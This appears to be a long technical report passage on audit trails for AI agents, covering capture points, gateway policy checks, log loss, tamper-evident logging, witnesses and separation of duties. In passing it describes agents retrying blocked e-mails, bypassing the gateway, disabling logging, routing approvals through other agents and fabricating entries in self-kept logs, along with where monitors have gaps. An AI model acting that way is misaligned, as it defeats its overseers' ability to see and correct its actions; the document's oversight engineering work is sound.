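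**The services the agent contacts**, such as the database and the mail provider, keep records of what they received. The agent doesn't write these records, and the company doesn't either if another firm runs the service. TechRadar's piece criticises the US agencies for listing the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network as layers to monitor but omitting the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts.

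A service's records don't show attempts that never reached it. They can also name the wrong actor, for example when an agent logs in with an employee's password. Some members of the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, report that private equity firms have connected assistants to SharePoint and e-mail systems in this way.

A service's operator can turn off its logging or delete its records on schedule. An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, and Services Australia learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. According to TechRadar, 90 days is a typical retention period. On that schedule, the agency would have had six days left to save the relevant log entries.

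### The six events at each capture point

The table omits the agent's own report because that report could mention all six events or none of them. The table describes a system in which the policy check is part of the gateway and each capture point works properly.

| Event | Runtime | Gateway | Operating system and network | Contacted services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: request | Full text | Only what the runtime passes on | An incoming connection | Nothing, unless the request came through a chat service |
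| E2: query | Query and result | Query, result and policy decision | Connection to the database and amount of data | Query and the account used |
| E3: blocked e-mail | Attempted call and refusal | Full draft, rule and decision | At most a connection to the gateway | Nothing |
| E4: second draft | Full text | Nothing until the agent submits it | Nothing, unless the agent saves a file | Nothing |
| E5: approval | That an approval arrived | Approver, time and text shown, if the gateway handles approvals | At most a connection | At most the approver's login |
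| E6: sent e-mail | Call and reply | Submitted text and decision | Connection to the mail server and amount of data | Message, recipients and delivery status |

The mail provider has the best record of E6 but none of E3, because the block worked. An auditor who relied only on outside firms' records would miss the retry. For this complaint, the company needs at least a gateway's record of the block and the approval, the runtime's copy of the request and drafts, and the provider's record of what it sent.

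Comparing overlapping records can also expose problems that neither record would show alone. If the provider lists an e-mail that is missing from the gateway's log, either the gateway failed or the agent found another route.

### The delay from checking every call

A gateway adds a step to every tool call, so a company might worry about speed. Nian and colleagues measured the speed of Aegis, the checking program mentioned earlier. Aegis extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer.

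Across 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of the calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a 1-second response. The three tool calls in the example, at E2, E3 and E6, would add about 25 milliseconds in total.

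The figure covers extracting the text, a round trip to the checking service, classification and policy evaluation. Aegis also signs its records and links them with hashes, but the paper does not list signing or storage among the steps it timed. The calls were made one after another, so the test gives little evidence of how a gateway would perform when serving many agents at once. Human review of a held call would take far longer than any of these steps.

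Blocking can also stop harmless calls. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but it also flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless calls a day would have to deal with about 120 false alarms daily. A gateway that only recorded calls would avoid them, but it would also have let the first e-mail through at E3. The measurements are good evidence that delay is a weak excuse for not having a gateway, but weaker evidence of how one performs in a busy company.

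### Events that nobody wrote down

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that the software failed to record. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but regard the problem as open. A scan of the agent's code before deployment could find some gaps in advance, such as an e-mail tool with no logging where the agent calls it.

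The company can give each capture point append-only permission, which allows it to add entries but not to change or delete them. This permission should belong to the gateway or the runtime, not to the agent, which could otherwise add false entries. Append-only permission limits the damage a faulty or compromised writer can do to earlier entries, but it doesn't force the writer to record anything or stop an administrator from removing entries later.

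The gateway should also record an action before carrying it out. For E6, it would write "about to send", with a hash of the e-mail, and wait for the log store to confirm the entry before contacting the mail server. It would then add the result. If the machine crashed before adding the result, the auditor would find the "about to send" entry alone and could ask the mail provider whether the e-mail had gone out. If the gateway wrote only after sending, the same crash could leave a sent e-mail with no entry. The auditor needs the result as well as the first entry, because "about to send" doesn't prove that the agent sent anything.

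Numbering the entries shows when one is missing. If the log jumps from 41 to 43, someone should look for 42. The capture point must assign the number before it sends the entry, because a log store that numbers entries on arrival would give 42 to the next entry it received and hide the loss. Each capture point also needs its own sequence, or two of them could use the same number.

Sequence numbers don't help an auditor detect missing entries at the end of a log, because there is no later entry to show the gap. To address this, the gateway can write regular "still running" entries, for example every minute, that include the last number it used. If the log ends at 41 and the next "still running" entry gives 44, three entries are missing. If these entries stop for seven minutes, the auditor knows which period to check against other records. However, an action that bypasses the gateway never gets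 a number, and the "still running" entries continue as normal. An auditor can detect such an action only by comparing the log with records from another capture point.

### Losses under load

Even a correctly placed log can lose entries when several programs write to it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested this on a system that keeps its ledger, an append-only file of decisions and actions, outside the agent's reach. When the system handled test cases one at a time, the ledger was complete, with entries for the decision, execution, receipt and closing of each case.

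With several writers at once, the results were much worse:

| Simultaneous writers | Entries lost before the fix |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The tests also left 12 torn lines, or incompletely written entries. Jing fixed the problem by adding a lock that let only one program write at a time and by making the system force each entry onto the disk before continuing. After that, no entries went missing in five repetitions each with one, two, four and eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

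The software that reads the ledger skipped malformed lines without warning. An auditor could have searched the ledger for E5, found nothing and concluded that nobody had approved the e-mail. Jing's remedy is a separate check that counts the malformed lines.

Searches of the ledger were also slow, and the system makes them while it works, for example to look up an approval. At Sharif's estimate of 10,000 records a day, one agent would produce 50,000 lines in five days. With a file of that length, the original version, which read from the beginning, took about 164 milliseconds to find a recent entry and 676 to find the oldest. When Jing changed it to read backwards from the end, the times fell to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. But in a longer test with mixed work, looking up a very old approval became about 30% slower after the change, and Jing warns that an attacker could use such searches to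 slow the system down.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher who tested his own software on a single Windows computer. The percentages are for a file without proper locking, so a company that uses an established database should not expect to lose a third of its entries. More generally, a test with one writer can show complete coverage for a log that loses entries under normal use. A company should test with at least as many simultaneous writers as it expects, and compare the number of entries sent with the number stored.

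### Halting the agent or carrying on

If the log store stops responding between E5 and E6, the company must either hold the e-mail (failing closed) or send it without a record (failing open).

Halting the agent when logging fails keeps the record complete, but it makes the agent depend on the log store. A full disk could stop all outgoing e-mail, and anyone able to fill the disk could do this deliberately. Stopping abruptly can also do harm midway through a task, such as moving records from one database to another. Letting the agent continue avoids these problems but creates a worse one for the auditor, because an attacker can disable the log and then act without being recorded. A manipulated agent could do the same if it had access to the logging software.

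The US agencies' practices favor stopping agents when monitoring fails. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, and for operators to confirm that logging and the other safeguards work before restarting agents. This advice is mainly for developers who train and test highly capable agents. In that work, an unrecorded hour could be dangerous and a delay does relatively little harm, so a hospital's scheduling agent might need a different rule.

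Most companies would do well to decide, action by action, what an agent may do while the log store is down. An e-mail agent could keep writing drafts, since a draft affects nobody outside the company. It should not send anything, because the company can't recall an e-mail. Querying customer records is a harder case. A query changes nothing in the database, but it puts personal data into the agent's working text, so the company may want to block queries too.

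A local buffer that holds entries until the gateway can deliver them would let the agent keep working during short interruptions. The agent must not be able to access the buffer, and the entries must keep their original times and numbers. The buffer also needs a size limit, and the agent must stop when the buffer is full. The log should show when the interruption began and ended, and who, if anyone, allowed the agent to continue.

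### Attributing text after the logs are lost

Logs are sometimes lost or never reach the person who needs them. Someone may paste an agent's output into a ticket or report without saying where it came from, and when several suppliers are involved, each may hold only part of the trail. Nian and colleagues report experiments with implicit execution tracing, a method that hides a signature in the output text and was developed by a group of researchers that overlaps with theirs.

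A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from several likely candidates. The method slightly shifts these choices in a pattern set by a secret key, with a different pattern for each agent. An auditor with the keys can later slide a window along the text, score each passage against the patterns and look for the points where one agent's pattern changes to another's.

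The researchers tried this with groups of four to six agents that passed work along a chain, through a central agent or down a tree. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%, measured as shared text divided by all the text in either version.

It did much worse when the researchers removed every agent identifier. Attribution to the right agent fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the alternatives. Nian and colleagues call this result "non-trivial", but a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The alternatives scored well below chance, which suggests that the measure is stricter than simply picking an agent, so the comparison with chance may be unfair. Even so, an auditor should not assign blame based on scores this low.

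The method also must be in place before the model writes the text. It recovers the order of passages in the final text, but not which agents communicated with each other. If one agent had written the e-mail and another had edited it, the method might indicate which of them added the account number. It could not show what the database returned at E2, whether the check blocked a draft at E3 or who approved the e-mail at E5, because those events leave no signature in the text.

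## How later changes are prevented or revealed

Suppose the gateway recorded all six events correctly, and an administrator who had loosened the policy check now wants to delete the entry for E3. The company can protect the record in two ways. Write-once storage prevents anyone from altering or deleting an entry before a set date. Tamper-evident methods let an auditor detect a change but don't prevent it.

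Preventing changes keeps the original entry available, whereas an auditor who can only detect them may learn only that the entry is gone. But prevention depends on whoever runs the storage. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop a dishonest custodian from destroying or altering digital records, so they aim to guarantee detection instead.

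### Write-once storage

Some older write-once systems used discs that physically could not be rewritten. Today software usually enforces the restriction. The storage service attaches a date to each file and rejects any request to overwrite or delete the file before that date.

Cloud services commonly offer two retention modes. In one, an administrator with a special permission can delete a file early or shorten its retention period. In the other, nobody at the company can do either, not even the account owner. Amazon's storage service calls these governance mode and compliance mode.

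The weaker mode protects against accidents, ordinary staff and a manipulated agent. If the administrator in the example held the special permission, this mode would not stop him or an intruder who stole his password. The stricter mode stops both, but it also prevents the company from removing an entry it should never have stored, such as one containing a customer's account number.

Even the stricter mode has gaps:

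- If the gateway uploads its log at midnight, anyone with access to the gateway can edit E3 until then.
- Some services let users add a newer version of a protected file, or a marker that hides it. The original survives, but an auditor who opens only the latest version won't see it.
- Closing the whole storage account may destroy files that nobody could delete one by one.
- The protection ends on the set date, even if an investigation is still going on.

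Crosby and Wallach also note in their slides that the security of "write only" appliances depends on the appliances working correctly. An outsider can't tell from a copy of the log whether the storage was in the stricter mode when the company wrote the log.

### A hash chain for the six events

A hash chain lets a reader check the entries themselves. Let e₁ to e₆ be the texts of the six entries, H a hash function, and ‖ the joining of two texts. Starting from a fixed value h₀, the software computes a fingerprint for each entry:

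hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

The fingerprint for E3 is therefore h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃). h₂ depends on the first two entries, so h₃ depends on the first three, and h₆ on all six.

Now the administrator changes the outcome in e₃ from "blocked" to "allowed". An auditor recomputes the fingerprints and compares them with the stored ones. The values below are invented and shortened to four characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

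| Entry | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| E2 | 9c07 | 9c07 |
| E3 | b25e | 41d8 |
| E4 | 7d13 | e60a |
| E5 | 06cb | 92f5 |
| E6 | d894 | 1b3c |

The first mismatch is at E3. If the administrator also replaces the stored b25e with 41d8, the first mismatch moves to E4, because the software computed 7d13 from b25e. Deleting E3 causes a mismatch at E4 for the same reason, and swapping two entries also causes a mismatch.

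The checking program can also indicate what kind of change someone made. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls. The system's checker reports the first break in the chain and identifies it as a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous entry or a change to an entry's own content.

### Rewriting the chain or cutting off its end

The hash function is public, so if the administrator can write to the whole file, he can also recompute the fingerprints for E3 to E6 and store the new values. The result is a valid chain, and an auditor who has only this file can't distinguish it from the original.

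Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the administrator deletes E4, E5 and E6, he doesn't need to recompute anything, because h₃ doesn't depend on them. The remaining log ends with a blocked e-mail, so an auditor would conclude that the policy check had worked and the agent had given up.

Someone outside the company who had kept a copy of h₆ could expose both changes, since the rewritten chain ends in a different value and the shortened one ends before h₆. *aiAuthZ* recommends keeping the latest fingerprint in outside storage because nothing else would reveal that a privileged user had rewritten the whole table. Without an outside copy, a hash chain mainly detects disk errors and careless edits.

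### Destroying old keys

Requiring a secret key also makes rewriting harder. A message authentication code (MAC) is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can compute. But if the logging machine always uses the same key, an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key and can forge every entry.

In 1997, Bellare and Yee proposed that the machine regularly replace its key and destroy the old one, so that an intruder who arrives later can't forge earlier entries. This property is called forward integrity. *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, by Ma and Tsudik, credits Bellare and Yee with first defining the version that also covers the order of entries.

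Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a similar scheme, which works as follows:

1. The logging machine agrees on a first key, k₁, with a trusted server elsewhere.
2. It writes E1, computes h₁, and uses k₁ to compute a MAC of h₁.
3. It derives k₂ from k₁ with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and destroys k₁.
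4. It repeats this for each entry. The server, which still has k₁, can derive any later key and check the MACs.

If an intruder takes over the machine just after E4, he finds k₅ and can write false versions of E5 and E6 with valid MACs. He would need k₃ to change E3, and he can't work out k₃ from k₅.

Ma and Tsudik find two weaknesses in the scheme. The first is that an intruder can truncate the log unnoticed unless the server knows how many entries to expect. He will often want to delete the entries made just before he got in, since they may show how he did it. Ma and Tsudik say Bellare and Yee's scheme has the same weakness.

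The other weakness arises when a reader asks the server to check only the newest MAC. The intruder can change E3, recompute the hash chain and create a valid MAC for the newest entry. The old MACs for E3 and E4 no longer match, but nobody notices until someone checks them individually.

Ma and Tsudik fix this by combining all the MACs into one running value and deleting the individual ones. An intruder can add to this value but can't remove the contribution of E4, so he can't cut off the end of the log. But a reader who wants to check one entry has to check them all.

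None of these schemes protects entries that the machine writes after the takeover, unless a trusted server or special hardware helps renew the keys. They also don't stop a company that runs both the logging machine and the trusted server from forging entries. The company has k₁, so it can derive k₃ and forge E3.

### Signatures for outside readers

With a message authentication code (MAC), anyone who can check an entry can also forge one, because both tasks need the same key. A company therefore couldn't safely give that key to the lawyer of a customer who complained. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses digital signatures instead, which would let the lawyer check entries without being able to forge them.

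The company must sign entries as it writes them. Nian and colleagues point out that a later signature can't show that the record was unchanged before it was signed. If the company signs its log only after the complaint arrives, the administrator has had a day to edit E3, and the signature will protect any change he made.

The company also can't plausibly deny producing the log once the lawyer has a signed copy. If it later presents a different log signed with the same key, the lawyer can show that the company signed two conflicting records.

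### Merkle trees

Hash chains are awkward for auditors who care about only a few entries. To check that E3 belongs to a chain with a known final fingerprint, an auditor has to process every later entry as well. Crosby and Wallach avoid this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. For the six events, the software does the following:

1. It hashes each entry separately, giving a₁ to a₆.
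2. It hashes neighbouring pairs: b₁ = H(a₁ ‖ a₂), b₂ = H(a₃ ‖ a₄) and b₃ = H(a₅ ‖ a₆).
3. It combines the first two results: c = H(b₁ ‖ b₂).
4. It combines c with the remaining pair to get the root: r₆ = H(c ‖ b₃).

A change to any entry changes every hash above it, up to the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains.

Suppose an auditor has the root r₆ and the text of E3. To prove that E3 is in the log, the custodian supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of a₄, b₁ and b₃. The auditor hashes E3 to get a₃, then combines a₃ with a₄ to get b₂, b₂ with b₁ to get c, and c with b₃ to get a root. If this root equals r₆, the log contains exactly that version of E3. The auditor doesn't need the text of the other entries.

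Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. An agent that produced 10,000 records a day would take about 105 days to fill that log. In Crosby and Wallach's test with 80 million entries, a proof took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, so it could have processed the agent's daily output in about six seconds.

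The tree also allows a consistency proof, which shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root, c, when the log had four entries. When the company later presents r₆, it also supplies b₃, and the auditor checks that H(c ‖ b₃) equals r₆. If the administrator had changed E3 in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different value in place of c, and the check would fail. For other log sizes, the proof may need a few more hashes.

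Crosby and Wallach extend the tree so that an auditor can also check search results. If the gateway marks E3 as a blocked attempt, every hash above E3 carries the same mark. An auditor who asks for all blocked attempts can then verify that the custodian hasn't left any out. This works only if the gateway marked the entries correctly.

These proofs are useless if nobody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is honest, and that whoever submits entries passes the resulting roots to auditors immediately. Auditors can check a random sample of the roots. If they check 10%, a custodian who tampers 50 times has about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice, though one who tampers once has a 90% chance.

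The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency. A certificate is a digital document that a browser uses to confirm a website's identity, and a fraudulent one lets an attacker impersonate the site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public append-only logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. According to *Right to History* (2026), the system now protects billions of certificates.

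Google's documentation on these data structures distinguishes checks that each client can make from full audits, which require downloading the whole dataset. Google expects only a few dedicated auditors to do full audits. An agent's audit trail may have even fewer auditors, because the company can't publish a log full of customer data. It can publish the roots, but outsiders won't be able to browse the entries for anything suspicious.

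### Witnesses

An inclusion proof shows only that an entry belongs to the log with a particular root. The company could therefore keep two logs, and give the regulator the root of one that contains E3 and the customer's lawyer the root of one that doesn't. Each reader would receive valid proofs. Engineers call this a split view.

The two readers could expose it by comparing roots. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for preserving evidence of agent runs, notes that Certificate Transparency's designers called for clients to exchange signed roots for this purpose but left the method to future work. *NovaFabric* instead adopts a proposal by Syta and colleagues in which independent witnesses must sign each root before a client accepts it.

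A witness can check that the company has only added to the log without seeing any customer data. The witness keeps the last root it signed and asks for a consistency proof when the company presents a new one. If the proof shows that the new log extends the old one, the witness signs the new root. If not, it refuses and keeps both roots as evidence. This check also exposes truncation, because a log cut back to three entries can't extend one with six.

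Using several witnesses makes collusion harder. Suppose there are five, and readers accept a root only if at least three have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. Anyone who obtained both signed roots could identify that witness. If readers required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

Witnesses also help establish when the company wrote an entry. If the approval at E5 is not in the log with the noon root but is in the one o'clock log, the company added it between those times. An administrator who set the machine's clock back to make the approval look earlier would be caught if the witnesses used their own clocks.

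The company can still rewrite any entry it has added since the witness last signed a root, so hourly signatures leave up to an hour of entries unprotected. A witness that holds only roots also can't restore a deleted entry. To restore one, the company needs copies on other machines, preferably in write-once storage.

### Testing the four-level scale

Nian and colleagues grade the integrity of a record on four levels:

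- Level 0 (none): someone can change entries without detection.
- Level 1 (append-only): nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them.
- Level 2 (hash-chained): changing one entry invalidates the links that follow.
- Level 3 (signed): signatures on entries or batches let third parties check the record without relying on the original system.

They found that only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection, so most systems would benefit from moving up the scale. But the scale doesn't take into account who holds the signing key. If the company signs with its own key, it can change E3, recompute the chain and sign everything again. The new log would still be at Level 3, and the lawyer's check would succeed.

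A signature made with the operator's own key doesn't protect against changes by the operator, unless someone else already has an earlier signed copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that readers of an append-only log still have to trust the operator if the operator also runs the log.

The order of the levels is also questionable. A Level 1 log in write-once storage that the company can't override may be safer from the company than a Level 3 log on its own server. It is more informative to ask which entries each method protects, and from whom:

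| Method | Intruder who takes over the logging machine | Administrator who can edit the log | Company that controls the log and its keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | None, if the intruder recomputes it | None, if the administrator recomputes it | None |
| Destroying old keys | Entries before the takeover, except perhaps the last few | Earlier entries, if the administrator has no old keys | None |
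| Signatures with the company's key | All signed entries, if the intruder can't use the key | All signed entries, if the administrator can't use the key | Only copies already given to others |
| Roots signed by witnesses | Entries up to the last signed root | Entries up to the last signed root | Entries up to the last signed root |
| Write-once storage, stricter mode | Entries already stored | Entries already stored | Entries already stored, if another firm runs the storage |

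This report's entries on signatures and hash chains assume that the attacker leaves a log that looks complete. Signing each log entry doesn't by itself reveal that someone has deleted the last ones.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines several of these methods in a prototype for AI agents. Each event has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy decision, any human approval (including the prompt shown to the approver), the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent used, the versions of the code, and any delegation from another agent. The prototype leaves out reasoning traces, partly because they vary between models and because providers may forbid logging them.

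The recorder links events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, usually of 100 events. It then combines each tree's root with the previous batch's value:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Here Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, and Rₜ is the value the recorder publishes. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next published value no longer matches the log. The recorder publishes these values on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can easily rewrite it. The events stay off the ledger.

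The researchers changed, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. They also created a second version of the log from each position. The table gives the share of changes that the verifier detected.

| Protection | Edit | Deletion | Reordering | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
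| Hash chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both, with a public ledger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain detected changes at nine of the ten positions. It missed only the change to the last entry, which has no successor to expose it, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that a hash chain misses a tenth of all tampering. The Merkle tree detected that change because the recorder had already stored the entry's hash in a completed batch. If the log had stopped halfway through a batch, the newest entries would not have had this protection.

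The chain alone caught the edits, so they must have left later fingerprints unchanged. The second-version test is therefore closer to what a dishonest custodian would do, and only the public ledger exposed the changes in that test. The researchers add that detecting truncation after a takeover requires copies on another machine.

The protection adds little time. The median time to record an event rose from 20.3 microseconds for a plain log to 47.6 for the full system, and the space needed rose from 272 to 512 bytes. (The paper's abstract presents the totals, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the increases, which are about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes.) The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder signs a ledger transaction at the end of each batch. It could sign these transactions in the background.

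This speed also helps a forger. At 48 microseconds per event, someone could rebuild a year's log of 10,000 events a day in about three minutes, so the effort of recomputing a chain is no deterrent.

Ledger fees depend heavily on the type of blockchain. The researchers measured the computing work for 100 transactions on a test network and used it to estimate the fees. Publishing the values for 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum ledger, but $2.30 on a secondary network built on top of it. For the agent with 10,000 events a day, that is roughly $251,000 a year on the main ledger or $84 a year on the secondary network. If the events were evenly spaced, the company would publish a value about every 14 minutes.

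In the researchers' search test, a text search of the plain log for policy decisions returned 79 results, of which one was relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant one. This is a good reason to use separate fields, but it has little to do with tamper evidence. Most of the data were artificial, but the researchers used 38 events from real coding agents to check the timing. They compared their design with a plain log and with stripped-down versions of the design, but not with signed files or other ways of involving an outside party.

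### Public ledgers and ordinary witnesses

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public ledger is worthwhile when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on whom to trust. For example, one company's agent might delegate a task to another company's agent, and each company might later blame the other. Neither would accept a log kept on the other's server. With a public ledger, anyone who has the event and its proof can check them, even if the company that recorded the event has gone out of business.

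The parties must still agree on which ledger account belongs to the company's recorder. Otherwise the company could publish two versions of its log from two accounts and later cite whichever suited it. Bindschaedler and colleagues want each recorder to announce its account separately, for instance in a signed statement. If the recorder publishes conflicting values for the same batch from that account, the earlier one counts, and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

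A ledger also doesn't make the evidence available. If the company loses E3 or refuses to hand it over, the published value proves that a log existed but not what it contained. The company can also delay publication while it edits recent entries, so someone has to watch for gaps in publication.

A simpler alternative is a time-stamping authority, a trusted service that signs a hash together with the current time. But it signs any hash it receives, so the company could have two versions stamped and show only one. A witness that requires a consistency proof before signing avoids this problem. Crosby and Wallach mention an even simpler option, publishing the root in a newspaper so that every reader sees the same one.

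For the e-mail agent, a few ordinary witnesses seem enough. The company could send an hourly root to its outside auditor, a large customer and an industry body, none of which would want to help it conceal a disclosure. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that an agreed outside log may be cheaper and simpler between regular partners. A public ledger makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers.

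### Entries that were false when written

None of these methods would reveal that a faulty gateway had recorded an approval at E5 when nobody had approved the e-mail. Crosby and Wallach accept this limit. Their design ensures that nobody can secretly alter or hide an entry once it has been correctly inserted, but a malicious program could still insert "garbage".

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that signatures and witnesses can't reveal events that the software never recorded. If the company omits a forbidden action from the log, the entries it signs and the fingerprints it gives to witnesses are the same as if the action had never happened, so the checks succeed in either case.

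The paper also cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small, but the hash chain's result is unsurprising, since every false entry was in place before the software computed the entry's fingerprint.

Special hardware might make false entries less likely. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a protected part of the processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. An auditor could then check that the company had run the published version of the gateway and not a version that recorded approvals nobody gave. The prototype doesn't include this feature, and a bug in the published version would still produce false entries.

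A verified log is therefore better evidence of a violation than of compliance. An authentic entry for an e-mail to a forbidden address may be enough on its own to establish a violation. To show that the agent sent no such e-mail, the auditor needs an independent record that would have included it, such as the mail provider's.

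## How the right to read is kept apart from the right to change

The basic test for permissions over an audit trail is whether any one person or process could change a record and also hide the change. For example, if the administrator who loosened the policy check wants to delete the entry for E3 without being detected, he must also control any evidence the deletion would leave. If the storage software reports deletions to a separate server, he can hide the deletion if he runs that server, but not if another team does.

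To apply the test, the company lists every way someone could get rid of E3, including indirect ones such as turning off the recording of blocked e-mails. For each one, it works out where the evidence would appear and who could suppress it. It then has to do the same for the people who keep the evidence. This could go on forever, because every list of deletions needs someone to look after it. In practice, the company stops at an outsider, such as a witness who holds an earlier fingerprint of the log.

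A shared program can break the separation between the gateway and the log store even if no employee has access to both. Many companies use a single program to install updates on all their machines. If that program can replace the software on both machines, an intruder who takes it over can loosen the gateway's policy check and erase the evidence from the log store.

Someone who can only read the log cannot change the evidence in it. Reading can still harm the people whose data the log contains, so the company also has to limit who can read it.

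### Clark and Wilson's bookkeeping rules

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published a comparison of military and commercial computer security. Military designers mainly wanted to stop people from reading secrets, while businesses cared more about stopping them from falsifying the books. Clark and Wilson argued that this difference called for different controls. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, their paper prompted a workshop that October, which NIST's predecessor co-sponsored.

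Clark and Wilson built their model on two ideas from bookkeeping. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which people may change data only through approved procedures that keep it consistent. Bookkeepers traditionally wrote in ink and corrected mistakes with new entries, so any sign of erasure suggested fraud. The second is separation of duties. If one employee orders goods, another records the delivery and a third authorises payment, the records should match unless the three conspire. An employee who did all three jobs could pay a fictitious supplier for goods that never arrived.

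In the Clark-Wilson model, each permission connects a person, a program and the data the program may work on. An auditor could be allowed to run a search program on the audit trail, while nobody would be allowed to open it in a text editor. The person who certifies a program may not also run it. Otherwise an engineer could certify a gateway that doesn't log blocked e-mails and then use it.

Separation of duties doesn't stop people who conspire, and it assumes that the parties are separate. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, agents, unlike humans, can in effect approve their own requests by routing them through one another. If the company replaced the human approver at E5 with a second agent that took instructions from the first, the approval would not provide an independent check.

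### NIST's current controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of safeguards written mainly for US federal agencies. Two of its controls, AC-5 and AU-9, address how to keep the right to read logs apart from the right to change them. NIST published the current revision in 2020, and neither control appears in the list of changes for the August 2025 update.

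STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* sets out AC-5, the general control on separation of duties, which requires an organisation to identify the duties it needs to separate and define access permissions to match. The accompanying discussion, reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, states that security staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. Someone who can exempt the sales team from the policy check should therefore not run the log. The discussion also tells organisations to consider all their systems together, since a permission in the mail system and another in the storage account may each look harmless but be dangerous when one person holds both.

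AU-9 requires an organisation to protect audit information from unauthorised reading, modification and deletion, and to alert someone when it detects any of these. Audit information includes log settings and audit reports as well as the entries. NIST adds seven enhancements, of which four bear most directly on who holds which power:

- Separate storage, AU-9(2): the organisation keeps entries on a physically different system from the one they describe, so an intruder who takes over the agent's machine doesn't get the log as well.
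- Limited administrators, AU-9(4): only a chosen subset of privileged users may manage logging. NIST's reason is that people who are themselves subject to an audit might otherwise obstruct it or modify the records.
- Dual authorisation, AU-9(5): two authorised people must approve the movement or deletion of specified audit information. NIST suggests rotating this duty among staff to make collusion harder.
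- Read-only access, AU-9(6): chosen privileged users can read audit information but can't, for example, delete entries to cover up what they did.

The other three cover write-once media, cryptographic protection, and storage on a different operating system so that one software flaw doesn't expose both machines.

Agencies don't have to adopt every enhancement. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4)* places the limit on administrators in the moderate and high baselines, the sets of controls that NIST recommends for systems where a failure would do serious harm. AC-5 is in the same two baselines. By March 2025, the U.S. Department of Education had also expanded its own rules to include dual authorisation and read-only access, according to the version history in its *Information Technology (IT) Audit and Accountability (AU) Standard* (2025).

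The wording lets each organisation decide which administrators belong to the permitted subset, and a careless organisation could include nearly all of them. AU-9(2) requires a separate machine but not a separate owner, so it gives little protection against an administrator who has the passwords to both machines. A company that adopts these controls still needs to apply the test to named people and accounts.

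### Roles and powers

Under AU-6(7), one of NIST's related controls, organisations specify what each role may do with audit records, such as read, append or delete them. The table lists these permissions for the e-mail agent's audit trail. The capture service is the software that runs at a capture point, and the key holder controls the key that signs the entries. "Jointly" means that a second person, who doesn't report to the first, must approve.

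| Power | Agent | Capture service | System administrator | Custodian | Key holder | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append event records | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Read event records | No | No | No | Status only | No | Yes, as the task requires |
| Annotate | No | No | No | No | No | In a separate file |
| Export | No | No | No | On an approved request | No | Yes, and the software records it |
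| Set retention | No | No | No | Longer alone, shorter jointly | No | Can only block deletion |
| Delete after expiry | No | No | No | Jointly | No | No |
| Alter what is captured | No | No | Jointly | No | No | No |
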